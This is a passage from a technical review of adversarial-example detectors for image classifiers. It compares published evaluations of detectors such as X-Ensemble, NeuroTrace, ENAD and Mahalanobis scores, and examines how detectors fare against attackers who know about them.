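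NeuroTrace records which parts of the classifier become active as it processes an image. It turns this record into a graph whose nodes are neurons or channels (a channel is the output of one filter) and whose connections carry the weights between them. A graph neural network, which updates each node using information from its neighbours, then classifies the whole graph as clean or attacked. Unlike Metzen and colleagues' early detector, which used the activations of one layer, NeuroTrace can learn from how activity in one layer relates to activity in the next.

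The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD and a stronger version of PGD from AutoAttack. The black-box attacks were Square; SPSA, which estimates gradients by trying random changes; and SIT, which is designed to transfer well between classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on white-box attacks had an accuracy of 98.3% on each black-box attack. The detector trained on black-box attacks had an accuracy of 100% on FGSM and the AutoAttack method, and 96.7% on PGD. Every AUROC was at least 0.997.

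These scores rest on very little data. An accuracy of 98.33% corresponds to 59 correct out of 60, 96.67% to 58 out of 60, and an AUROC of 0.9989 to one wrongly ranked pair out of 900. These figures all fit a test set of 30 clean and 30 attacked images per attack. Even if a detector catches all 30 attacked images, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The paper also reports detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, which 30 clean images are too few to measure.

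The attacks were also all L∞ attacks with a large limit of 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps, nearly ten times the limit in Wang and colleagues' tests. Black-box and white-box attackers find changes differently, but the limit was the same for both, so good transfer between them is weaker evidence than good transfer from L∞ to L2 or L0 would be. Ben Hmida and colleagues also trained one detector on all six attacks. Its accuracy was at least 99.75% on each, but they note that this doesn't test unseen attacks.

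NeuroTrace and NSS both trained on gradient-based L∞ attacks, but NeuroTrace separated Square images from clean ones almost perfectly, while NSS tended to score Square images as less likely to be adversarial than clean ones. The minimax ensemble, which reads logits, also handled Square fairly well. A detector that reads the classifier's response may have a better chance against a new algorithm, because a successful attack has to change that response somewhere, while the marks it leaves on the pixels can take many forms. Reading the response is not always enough, though. The versions of X-Ensemble trained on a single attack family failed on the other family, even though four of their five networks read maps of the classifier's response.

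NeuroTrace is too slow for most live systems. Ben Hmida and colleagues give an extraction time of 15 to 25 milliseconds per image in one part of the paper, but they measured 16 to 21 seconds for the CIFAR-10 classifier. They recommend NeuroTrace for offline audits and investigating incidents.

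## Component experiments: where the gap comes from

X-Ensemble differs from its rivals in several ways. It uses interpretation maps as well as pixels, combines five networks, trains on attacked images and learns its features from data. Any of these differences could explain its lead, and comparing complete detectors can't separate their effects. A few experiments come closer to isolating these effects by changing one component and keeping most of the others fixed.

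### Pixels or interpretation maps

The cleanest of these experiments is in the X-Ensemble paper, where Wang and colleagues list the score of every sub-detector. The five sub-detectors share a design and a set of training attacks and differ only in their input. The table shows their AUROC values on CIFAR-10, averaged within each attack family.

| Input | L∞, grey-box | L2, grey-box | L∞, black-box | L2, black-box |
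|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradient | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| All five, combined | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The raw-pixel network detects L∞ attacks almost perfectly, so the maps can barely improve detection. On grey-box L2 attacks, it has the lowest average score of the five networks. It scores 0.83 on DeepFool, compared with 0.99 for the guided-backpropagation network. The maps may magnify DeepFool's very small changes because they come from the classifier that the attack exploits.

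The raw-pixel network also does slightly worse on these L2 attacks than TWS (0.91) and Mahalanobis (0.93). So training a neural network on attacked images isn't enough to beat the other two approaches, and X-Ensemble's L2 lead on CIFAR-10 depends on the maps.

The experiments give less support to the reasoning behind the maps. Wang and colleagues argued from the vanilla gradient, which appears in the attacker's formula, but it is one of the two weakest maps in the grey-box tests. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation, which filter or redistribute the signal as it passes back through the network, do better. The classifier's response clearly contains useful information about L2 attacks, though perhaps not for the reason Wang and colleagues gave.

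The maps also depend on which network the attacker used. When the attacker uses a substitute classifier, the vanilla-gradient network's score on untargeted PGD falls from 0.99 to 0.76, while the raw-pixel network's score rises from 0.98 to 1.00. The altered pixels are in the image regardless of which network the attacker used. On Fashion-MNIST, the choice of input matters much less, since raw pixels alone average 0.99 on grey-box L2 attacks.

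### Raw images, designed features or activations

A second comparison of inputs uses no neural detector. Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, trained simple models, such as a decision tree, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, to imitate the target classifier. An attack designed for a neural network may affect a simple model differently, so a disagreement between the simple model and the target classifier suggests that the input is adversarial.

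They measured the warning in three ways: whether the two models predict different labels, how far apart their predicted probabilities are, and whether confidence in the predicted label is low. They also gave the simple models three kinds of input: the raw image, the target classifier's activations, and a histogram of oriented gradients. The histogram is an older hand-designed description that records the directions in which brightness changes in each small cell of the image. For a Fashion-MNIST picture, it has 392 numbers.

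Their score combines the detection rate D with the share A of clean images that the detector accepts, and gives more weight to A:

h = 3.25 · D · A / (2.25 · D + A)

With D at 90 and A at 95, h is 93.4. Swapping the two values lowers it to 91.5.

On Fashion-MNIST, the best input depended on which of the three measures was used. For comparing labels, raw images worked best, followed by the designed histogram, and activations did clearly worse for most of the simple models. This may be because a model given the fooled classifier's activations tends to repeat the classifier's mistake. For low confidence, the order reversed, with activations ahead and both other inputs scoring below 50. The choice of input mattered least for the distance between probabilities.

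An input that works well for one kind of detector can therefore work poorly for another, which limits how far the X-Ensemble result generalises. The comparison also doesn't cover CIFAR-10, where Feldsar and colleagues report only activations because the simple models couldn't imitate the classifier well enough from raw images or histograms.

### A detector based on explanations

Like X-Ensemble, AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a 2018 detector for face recognition, uses explanations of the classifier's behaviour. It finds the neurons that respond to features a person would recognise, such as eyes and noses. It then strengthens those neurons, weakens the others, and flags the image if the predicted identity changes. Ma and Ye (2025) re-tested AmI in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*.

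AmI replaces the output v of each strengthened neuron with

v′ = 1.15 · v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (β · σ))) · v

where σ is the standard deviation of such outputs and β is a setting with a default of 60. For a neuron whose output is 10 standard deviations above the minimum, the default multiplies the output by 1.30. Setting β to 5 multiplies it by 2.01.

The original paper reported detection rates of 85–98% on six attacks. With the default β, Ma and Ye got 19–66%. They could match the published rates exactly only by choosing β separately for most of the attacks, at values from 8 to 19. A defender would have to know which attack to expect to choose β this way.

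In their test with the CW attack and a low β of 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the classifier, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the classifier still labelled correctly. In a smaller run with the default setting, it flagged only 10 of 4,251 correctly labelled images and caught 10 of the 13 that fooled the classifier. The correctly labelled images were failed attacks rather than untouched photographs, so the false-positive rate on ordinary faces could be different. The 2018 evaluation used only adversarial examples, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

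AmI's results also changed with the operating system and the software framework. Attacks on two of the faces fooled the classifier on a Mac but not on Windows, although both machines used PyTorch. These tests involved only a handful of images, but they suggest that part of a gap between two detectors' published results could come from the machines that ran them.

AmI compares predictions by a fixed rule, whereas X-Ensemble's networks learn from examples how attacked maps differ from clean ones. The re-test is therefore not direct evidence against X-Ensemble, but it shows that using explanations doesn't by itself make a detector reliable.

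### What combining adds

X-Ensemble combines its sub-detectors with a random forest, which adds little on known attacks. Wang and colleagues report 32 known-attack tests, covering two datasets, two settings and eight attacks. Compared with the best sub-detector in each test, the forest ties in 15 and does worse in 17, usually by a small margin. Averaged over all 32 tests, it scores 0.954, compared with 0.950 for the guided-backpropagation network alone.

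The grey-box CIFAR-10 results support the claim that the forest adds robustness. The forest is never more than 0.02 below the best sub-detector in that setting, while the guided-backpropagation network falls 0.07 behind on untargeted DDN. A defender also wouldn't know in advance which sub-detector would do best.

The black-box results are less favourable to the forest. On L2 attacks against Fashion-MNIST, it averages 0.94, lower than three of its five sub-detectors, and guided backpropagation reaches 0.98. The forest's largest shortfall in any test is 0.08, barely smaller than guided backpropagation's 0.09.

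Combining distribution-based detectors also works. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) built ENAD from three of them: the Mahalanobis score, LID and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around clean activations and measures where an input lies relative to it. Each detector produces a score at several layers of the target classifier, and a logistic regression weights all the scores.

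The three detectors often caught different images, so combining them could improve detection. ENAD had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 22 of 24 known-attack tests. Its average gain over the best single detector in each test was about 0.010, and about 0.018 on the harder attacks, DeepFool and CW. X-Ensemble's forest showed no such gain over its best sub-detectors, perhaps because they were already close to perfect in the grey-box tests.

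ENAD's advantage depends on knowing the attack. When Craighero and colleagues fitted everything on FGSM and tested on other attacks, ENAD had the best AUROC in only 7 of 18 tests. The one-class machine alone was best in 9. The worst case was a DenseNet classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

| Detector | FGSM, used for fitting | BIM, new |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.99 | 0.31 |
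| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One-class machine | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| ENAD | 1.00 | 0.60 |

LID had looked almost perfect on FGSM, so nothing in the fitting data showed that it would rank BIM images the wrong way round. This error lowered the combined score, even though the other two detectors still worked.

Feldsar and colleagues' results with simple models suggest that combining models helps most when the single models are weaker. Ensembles raised the harmonic score by at most 0.11 points on MNIST, where single models were already strong, and by up to 10.5 points on CIFAR-10, where they were weaker. Combining two different measures also helped. On CIFAR-10, comparing labels caught 84% of CW images but only 20% of PGD images with an L∞ limit of 0.2. Flagging images with low confidence caught 54% of the CW images and 100% of the PGD images. Using both measures caught 85% and 100%, respectively,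 and flagged 4.7% of clean images.

### The effect of training on the attack

Yun and colleagues list scores for some detectors trained both with and without the test attack. Each detector's design stays the same, so the difference in its scores comes from the training data. The table includes LID and LNG (latent neighbourhood graph), a 2021 detector that compares an input with its neighbours in a stored reference set.

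| Detector and dataset | Attack | Attack absent from training | Attack in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNG, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LNG, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| LID, CIFAR-10 | Square | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| LID, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| LID, ImageNet | PGD | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| LNG, ImageNet | PGD | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Most of these differences are far larger than X-Ensemble's average lead over its best rival, which is at most about 0.05, and none of them requires changing the features. On ImageNet, LID goes from near chance to almost perfect with the same distances as input, because the final classifier learns how to weight them for PGD.

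A detector can also do well without any attacked images. Yun and colleagues' own detector, which reconstructs the classifier's intermediate activations, is an example. The first part of its score is

RT(x) = (ln K − H) · ln(average reconstruction error)

K is the number of reconstructed layers. H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, so it is high when the errors are similar and low when one is much larger than the rest. Suppose there are four layers and the average error is 2. If all four errors equal 2, then H equals ln 4 and the score is 0. If three errors are 0.5 and one is 6.5, the score is about 0.9.

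The formula reflects an assumption that attacks cause a few large shifts between layers. Yun and colleagues tested this by comparing clean images with altered copies across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. At least one shift exceeded its normal range in 87.5% of attacked copies, compared with 3.6% of copies with harmless changes such as cropping or noise.

The second part, LT, measures how much the prediction changes relative to the activations when the detector slightly transforms the image. On CIFAR-10, the two parts combined scored above 0.99 on FGSM and AutoAttack and 0.96 on Square. LNG scored only 0.84 on AutoAttack, even though it was trained on AutoAttack examples. Training on adversarial examples therefore gives some detectors a large advantage, but a detector with a good enough signal can do well without them.

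Combining the two parts didn't always help. On CW attacks against ImageNet, they scored 0.92 and 0.94 separately but 0.91 together. One possible reason is that the combined score converts each part to a standard normal scale and adds the squares, so an unusually low value counts as much as an unusually high one. For example, a clean image with values of −2.3 and 0 would get 5.3, while an attacked image with values of 1.5 and 1.5 would get 4.5.

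Attacks can also influence a detector that doesn't train on them, through its settings. Feldsar and colleagues chose the settings of several detectors using examples of one attack, then tested them on others. On Fashion-MNIST, MagNet caught every BIM image when tuned on BIM and none when tuned on DeepFool. Feature squeezing had a harmonic score of 82.1 after tuning on all the attacks but 38.8 after tuning on CW alone. The published score of a detector described as needing only clean images may therefore still depend on the attacks its designers used to choose its settings.

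### Steganalysis features

The X-Ensemble comparison did not use the strongest designed features available. Steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, has its own designed features, and a hidden message, like an attack, is a small change that people don't notice. In 2019 Jiayang Liu and colleagues applied these features to adversarial examples in *Detection Based Defense Against Adversarial Examples From the Steganalysis Point of View*.

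One such set, called SPAM, records how often particular differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another. For example, a smooth row with brightness values of 100, 101, 101 and 102 has differences of 1, 0 and 1. If an attack alternately adds and subtracts 8 steps, the row becomes 108, 93, 109 and 94, and the differences become −15, 16 and −15. A classifier can learn that such sequences are rare in photographs. An attack that changed the pixels smoothly would be harder to detect.

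A fair test would use the same attacked images to train a detector on SPAM features and a network on raw pixels. Yun and colleagues include SPAM only in a comparison against detector-aware attackers, which doesn't show how it would rank on ordinary attacks. In Granese and colleagues' simultaneous-attack test, adding feature squeezing improved the neural ensemble's weakest scores, which is better evidence that hand-designed signals add something.

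### When compression looks like an attack

Most of the experiments so far compare attacked images with clean ones from the same tidy benchmark. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tested their detectors on messier data. They attacked classifiers that label pictures of faces as real or generated. They changed each pixel value in 1,002 generated faces by at most 2 brightness steps to get them classified as real, then looked for ways to flag the altered images.

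In the first attempt, they cropped each image in three ways, ran it through eight classifiers and recorded how much each output changed. The best of these 24 measurements had an AUROC of 0.76 on its own, and some were below 0.5. A random forest that used all 24 reached 0.98. Combining these weak signals raised AUROC much more than combining did in X-Ensemble or ENAD.

The forest then misclassified many ordinary compressed photographs as adversarial. JPEG compression discards fine detail block by block and leaves a faint pattern, and the classifiers' outputs shifted in nearly the same way for compressed real images as for attacked ones. On the full test set, the false-positive rate was 6.7% for images with an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more, 43.1% for quality in the 60s and 87.2% below 50. The average over the 6,002 images in this breakdown was about 27%.

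The confusion may come partly from the attack, which Kim and colleagues designed to survive compression by simulating JPEG at every step. The training data may also contribute. When they used the method to separate attacked images from compressed real ones directly, it reached 0.95, so training on compressed images could reduce the false alarms.

Next they tried the Mahalanobis score, expecting compressed photographs to lie close to other real images and attacked ones to lie farther away. With a single layer, however, the AUROC for separating attacked from compressed images was between 0.01 and 0.18 for two classifiers, which means the compressed photographs nearly always lay farther out than the attacked ones.

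Using five layers of one network and a logistic regression seemed to fix this. In a pilot with 100 images in each of four categories, the ensemble separated attacked images from real, generated and compressed ones with an AUROC of 1.000 in every comparison. But after Kim and colleagues refitted the Gaussians on the pilot images together with all 24,404 test images, the ensemble detected none of the 1,002 attacked images they had made themselves. Five attempted fixes, including rescaling the activations and using ratios of distances, raised the detection rate to at most 4.4%.

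The cross-validated AUROC stayed at 1.000 throughout because it measures ranking, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The threshold learned in the pilot failed because the average distance had grown from 224 to 1,514. Kim and colleagues attribute this growth to the wider spread of the full data, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a wider spread normally makes Mahalanobis distances shorter. The pilot may also have had too few images to estimate how the activations vary together, and its correction for this may have kept all the distances artificially small.

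Their last method, which was close to feature squeezing, smoothed each image with a small median filter and measured the change in the classifier's output. This hand-crafted measurement can be excellent or useless depending on the classifier. Across six classifiers built on the same pretrained network, its AUROC on the team's own attacked images ranged from 0.41 to 0.98. Kim and colleagues had trained three of the six on identical data, changing only how much of the network they adjusted and how, and these scored 0.53, 0.61 and 0.91.

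Compression weakened this signal too. The best classifier's score on the team's own attacks fell from 0.98 to 0.79 at JPEG quality 80. On face-swap images it fell from 0.89 to 0.68, and at quality 70 it was no better than guessing.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

Among the explanations for the gap, training on the attack has the strongest evidence. LID, LNG, ENAD and X-Ensemble itself all performed much worse in at least some cases when the test attack was missing from the training data, and the tuning experiments support the same explanation.

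The choice of input comes next. In a well-controlled comparison of X-Ensemble's sub-detectors, maps clearly help against L2 attacks but not against L∞ attacks. However, this evidence comes from one paper and one classifier design, and the experiments with simple models suggest that the best input depends on the detector.

More research groups have found evidence that combining detectors helps, but the gain is small when the individual detectors are already strong, and it can disappear on a new attack. Combining also helped ENAD, the simple models and the 24 output changes, so the benefit isn't limited to neural sub-detectors.

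Wang and colleagues proposed that the gap exists because neural networks extract better features than human designers do. This explanation has the weakest direct evidence. None of these experiments compares learned and hand-crafted features using the same attacked images, classifier access and number of sub-detectors.

The experiments also do not separate the effect of using different maps from the effect of using five networks. Wang and colleagues could have separated them by training five raw-pixel networks from different starting weights and combining them in the same way. These experiments do not show whether the causes would rank the same on another target classifier, although the median-filter results suggest that the classifier can matter more than the difference between two detectors.

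Compression is harder to allow for, because it could affect every kind of detector. In the deepfake experiments, it made both a learned combination and a distribution-based detector fail, but the experiments didn't include a network trained directly on attacked and compressed images. Such a network might learn to ignore JPEG artefacts, or it might treat them as a sign of attack if only the attacked images in its training set were compressed.

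## Experiments in which the attacker knows the detector

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attackers didn't know about the detector. Wang and colleagues also tested X-Ensemble against detector-aware attackers, who try to fool the classifier and the detector together, but didn't do the same for TWS, PixelDefend or the Mahalanobis score. Their ranking of the three kinds of detector therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector. The evidence on detector-aware attackers comes from separate tests, which use different classifiers, datasets and measures.

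### X-Ensemble's own tests

Wang and colleagues first attacked one sub-detector at a time and checked whether the resulting images also evaded the whole ensemble. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks.

| Sub-detector attacked | Images that escaped it | Images that escaped the ensemble | Share of those that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 98% | 34% | 11% |
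| Vanilla gradient | 69% | 27% | 11% |
| Guided backpropagation | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| Integrated gradient | 98% | 28% | 10% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the ensemble missed 33–45% of the images, which makes the range over both datasets 26–45%. Combining the sub-detectors clearly helped on CIFAR-10, where each sub-detector alone missed more images than the ensemble did. But the sub-detectors share weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, images aimed at one of them fooled each of the others 38–63% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, images aimed at the integrated-gradient network fooled the relevance-propagation network 93% of the time.

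In the test, 3–5% of all images fooled both the ensemble and the classifier, which is about 10% of the images that escaped the ensemble. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to fool both, but these attacks seem to have aimed only at a sub-detector. The unprotected classifier mislabels 14% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 8% of clean Fashion-MNIST images, so one would expect a similar rate even from an attack that didn't try to fool the classifier.

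In their other test, they attacked the classifier and the sub-detectors together. They measured the accuracy of the complete system, including the repair stage, so the test doesn't give a detection rate. The table compares the results with the system's accuracy against grey-box versions of the same targeted attacks.

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST, grey-box | Fashion-MNIST, informed | CIFAR-10, grey-box | CIFAR-10, informed | ImageNet, grey-box | ImageNet, informed |
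|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| CW | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DDN | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Accuracy under the informed attacks was 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 on clean images. An informed attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the ordinary attack, so a well-designed informed attack should never do less damage than the ordinary one. Here it did less damage in three of the nine cases and the same in two. In the other four, it lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.05. The two tests may have used different images, but the most likely explanation is that the informed attack was poorly designed to exploit what the attacker knew, which makes the accuracy figures less reassuring.

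The test also had gaps. On the two smaller datasets, it left out the sub-detector that reads relevance-propagation maps (X-Ensemble didn't include that sub-detector on ImageNet). It never attacked the random forest directly. The attack had to get every remaining sub-detector to classify the image as clean, which may be stricter than necessary, since the forest might accept an image that one sub-detector flags. The attack also had to produce a particular wrong label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that papers proposing a defence normally let the attacker accept any wrong label. This is easier for the attacker, so a defence that withstands it also withstands targeted attacks, but a defence that withstands targeted attacks may still fail when any wrong label will do.

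Wang and colleagues argued that no existing algorithm could attack a random forest directly. However, Tramèr and colleagues list established techniques for attacking defences that provide no useful gradients, and some of these require only the system's outputs. The random forest may still have made X-Ensemble harder to fool, but the experiment can't show by how much.

### How much detectors cost an informed attacker

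Several older tests measured protection by how much more an attacker has to change an image once a detector is in place. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three weak detectors and flagged an image if any of them did, but this raised the average change needed on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) also defeated every individual learned detector they tested, including the network that Metzen and colleagues had attached to a classifier.

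Both papers report the average L2 length of the attack's change to the image, so their results allow a rough comparison between the three kinds of detector. The retrained classifier in the table has an extra label for attacked images.

| Detector | Kind | Dataset | Change without detector | Change with detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | neural | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.1 |
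| Metzen and colleagues' network | neural | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.3 |
| Kernel density | distribution-based | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.9 |
| Feature squeezing | hand-crafted | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 | 2.8 |
| Feature squeezing | hand-crafted | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.4 |

By this measure the neural detectors gave the least protection, the opposite of the ranking in the X-Ensemble paper. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact order, because the classifiers and attacks differ between the papers, and an attack that fails to find the smallest possible change makes the detector look stronger than it is. Kernel density also did much worse on CIFAR-10, where it failed even against attackers who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner found that the attacked image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases.

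Feature squeezing nearly tripled the size of the change the attacker needed on CIFAR-10, to 0.601, but the change still wasn't visible. It was about a third of the length of an L∞ attack that shifts every value by 8 brightness steps. The evasive images also had a lower average suspicion score than the clean ones, 0.168 compared with 0.225.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen recent defences, including TWS, the hand-crafted detector in the X-Ensemble comparison, and a method for making ensembles more diverse. About four months earlier, Yu and colleagues had reported that TWS worked well even when the attacker knew everything about it. Almost all thirteen papers had reported tests with attacks that used knowledge of the defence.

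In a 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to how researchers tested their own defences. Many reused an informed attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without working out what would defeat the new one. Wang and colleagues similarly adapted an attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed for a single detector network. Tramèr and colleagues also found that a complicated defence often depends on one or two components, so an attacker may be able to ignore the rest. If X-Ensemble's forest relied mainly on a few of its five sub-detectors, an attacker might only have to evade those few.

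A failed informed attack can also lead a careful tester to overestimate a detector's robustness. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that measures how much predictions vary under dropout, it still caught 60% of the images from their first attempt. They defeated it only after changing how they set up the attack.

Tests with attackers who know the detector have since become routine. Zhou and colleagues, for example, gave an attacker full access to both the classifier and USAD, their two-sample test. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a learned detector from one network to another, uses only detector-aware attacks in its final evaluation.

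### The Mahalanobis score

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested the Mahalanobis score on images that reverse the usual adversarial example. The change is large and visible, and people can no longer tell what the picture shows, but the classifier still labels it correctly. For example, a photograph of a frog might be changed until it looks like coloured noise, while the network classifies it as a frog with almost complete confidence.

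In a pilot study, five people recognized 88% of CIFAR-10 images with small changes but only 8% of those with the largest changes, all of which the classifier still labeled correctly. Five people are too few for a precise estimate, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these unusual images and 98% of ordinary PGD images when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker took it into account, the detector flagged 0% of the unusual images. At least 99% of the attacks still achieved their aim, and the changes to the images stayed about as large, with an L2 length of 12.

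Borji also fitted a second detector to different data that the attacker couldn't access. The attacker's images evaded that one too, so knowing the type of detector was enough to evade it. A version with a separate covariance matrix for each class also had a detection rate of 0% once its threshold was chosen correctly. It had seemed to resist the attack at first, but with a threshold that flagged 77% of clean images.

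These images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the classifier's label doesn't have to change and the changes are about seven times as long as those of an ordinary 8-step L∞ attack on CIFAR-10. This gives the attacker far more room to get the desired output from the detector. We therefore can't infer from Borji's experiment alone what would happen with small changes that produce a wrong label.

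### A verifier trained on informed attacks

*Learning to Verify* fills part of that gap. It compares several detectors on ordinary adversarial examples, with each attack aimed at the detector under test. Its own detector is a second neural network, called a verifier, which starts as a copy of the target classifier. The verifier trains on clean images and on attacked ones made to fool both networks, and learns to recover the original label. When an image arrives, the classifier names a label and the suspicion score is

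score(x) = 1 − probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label

If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85. The system rejects the image if the score exceeds the threshold for that label, which is set so that about 5% of clean images are rejected.

The paper's "signatures" are patterns of hidden activations that separate real members of a class from attacked images labelled as that class. The finished detector doesn't use them, but they make the training attacks harder to recognise, because the attacked images must also resemble the wrong class inside the network.

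The table gives AUROC values against informed PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of 8 brightness steps. STL-10 is a ten-class set of larger photographs. The energy score is calculated from all the classifier's logits.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Mahalanobis, simplified | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
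| Energy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Highest class probability | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The simplified Mahalanobis score doesn't account for how activations vary together, so it isn't the full detector that Lee and colleagues proposed. But it fails on ordinary adversarial examples the same way Borji's versions failed on unusual ones. The defender can't exploit an AUROC near 0 by reversing the verdict, because an informed attacker would change the attack to match the reversed detector.

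The verifier is much better than these baselines, though not good enough to rely on. On CIFAR-10 it accepted 57% of the images that had fooled the classifier, while rejecting 5.6% of clean ones. The simplified Mahalanobis score accepted all of the attacked images, and the other baselines accepted at least 98%.

Only the verifier was trained against informed attacks in this comparison, so the results do not show that neural networks are inherently harder to evade. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, removing that training lowered the verifier's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.01 and raised the share of attacks it accepted from 54% to 99.8%. Without the training, the verifier did no better than the simplified Mahalanobis score.

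The signatures didn't help detection either. Removing them raised the CIFAR-10 score from 0.79 to 0.83, although the verifier then labelled clean images less accurately. Learning to label informed attacks correctly did help, and it makes the verifier close to a robust classifier. This fits Tramèr's theorem that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

Although the verifier trained only on PGD, it scored almost the same against two other informed L∞ attacks. It did much worse against an L2 attack, accepting about 95% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. X-Ensemble had a similar weakness when it trained on one attack family, but here the size of the perturbation may also matter. The L2 limit was 3.0, whereas shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness steps produces a perturbation with an L2 size of only 1.7. For STL-10 images at their original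 96 by 96 pixels, the same shift has an L2 size of about 5.2. The verifier accepted only 38% of the L2 attacks on STL-10, as one would expect if perturbation size explained much of the difference.

The three L∞ attacks give similar results, so the score of 0.79 probably isn't due to one badly run attack. But the detector's own designers chose these attacks. Given the record of the thirteen defences, it seems safer to treat 0.79 as an upper limit until someone else has tried to defeat the verifier.

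### How much real attackers know

One objection to these results is that few attackers know the detector so well. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that distinguish real from generated images, says that white-box attacks are largely unrealistic because deployed models rarely expose their internals, and that attacks needing many queries are often impractical. That leaves attacks crafted on a substitute network as the main threat. The paper assumes this and doesn't measure what attackers know, but the assumption is reasonable for many services that keep their models private.

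The earlier comparisons do still apply to attackers who don't know about the detector. Against them, X-Ensemble's black-box lead on L2 attacks still matters, as do the response-profile detector's good scores on unseen attacks. A detector that catches attacks made with standard software could be worth having even if an expert could get past it.

Keeping a detector's parameters secret doesn't protect it if the attacker knows its type. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen and colleagues' detector on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. When the attacker also knew the classifier, 84% of the resulting images evaded the other copy, and larger changes to the images raised this to 98%. Kernel density on MNIST was no harder to evade when the attacker had only a separate 5% of the training data. Borji's second Mahalanobis detector failed in the same way. *GeoDetect* (2026)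 includes this kind of attacker in its evaluation. The attacker knows the model and the detector's distance score, but not the clean images with which the detector compares each input.

Keeping the classifier secret seems to help more than keeping the detector secret. In another MNIST test by Carlini and Wagner, the attacker had no access to the parameters of a retrained classifier that also served as the detector. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, but the average change to the image was 5.3, compared with 2.26 for an attacker who knew everything. For an unprotected classifier, the average change rose by nearly the same amount, from 2.05 to 5.1, so almost all of the increase came from not knowing the classifier. Borji's unusual images depend even more on access to the classifier. When he made them with one ImageNet network, another network kept the correct label for only about 10%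 of them.

Many systems can't count on keeping the classifier secret, because they are built on networks that anyone can download. Wang and colleagues used a pretrained VGG16 as the target classifier in their ImageNet experiments. If a company did the same, an attacker who guessed which network it used could download the classifier and would then need to know only the type of detector to attempt the attacks described here.
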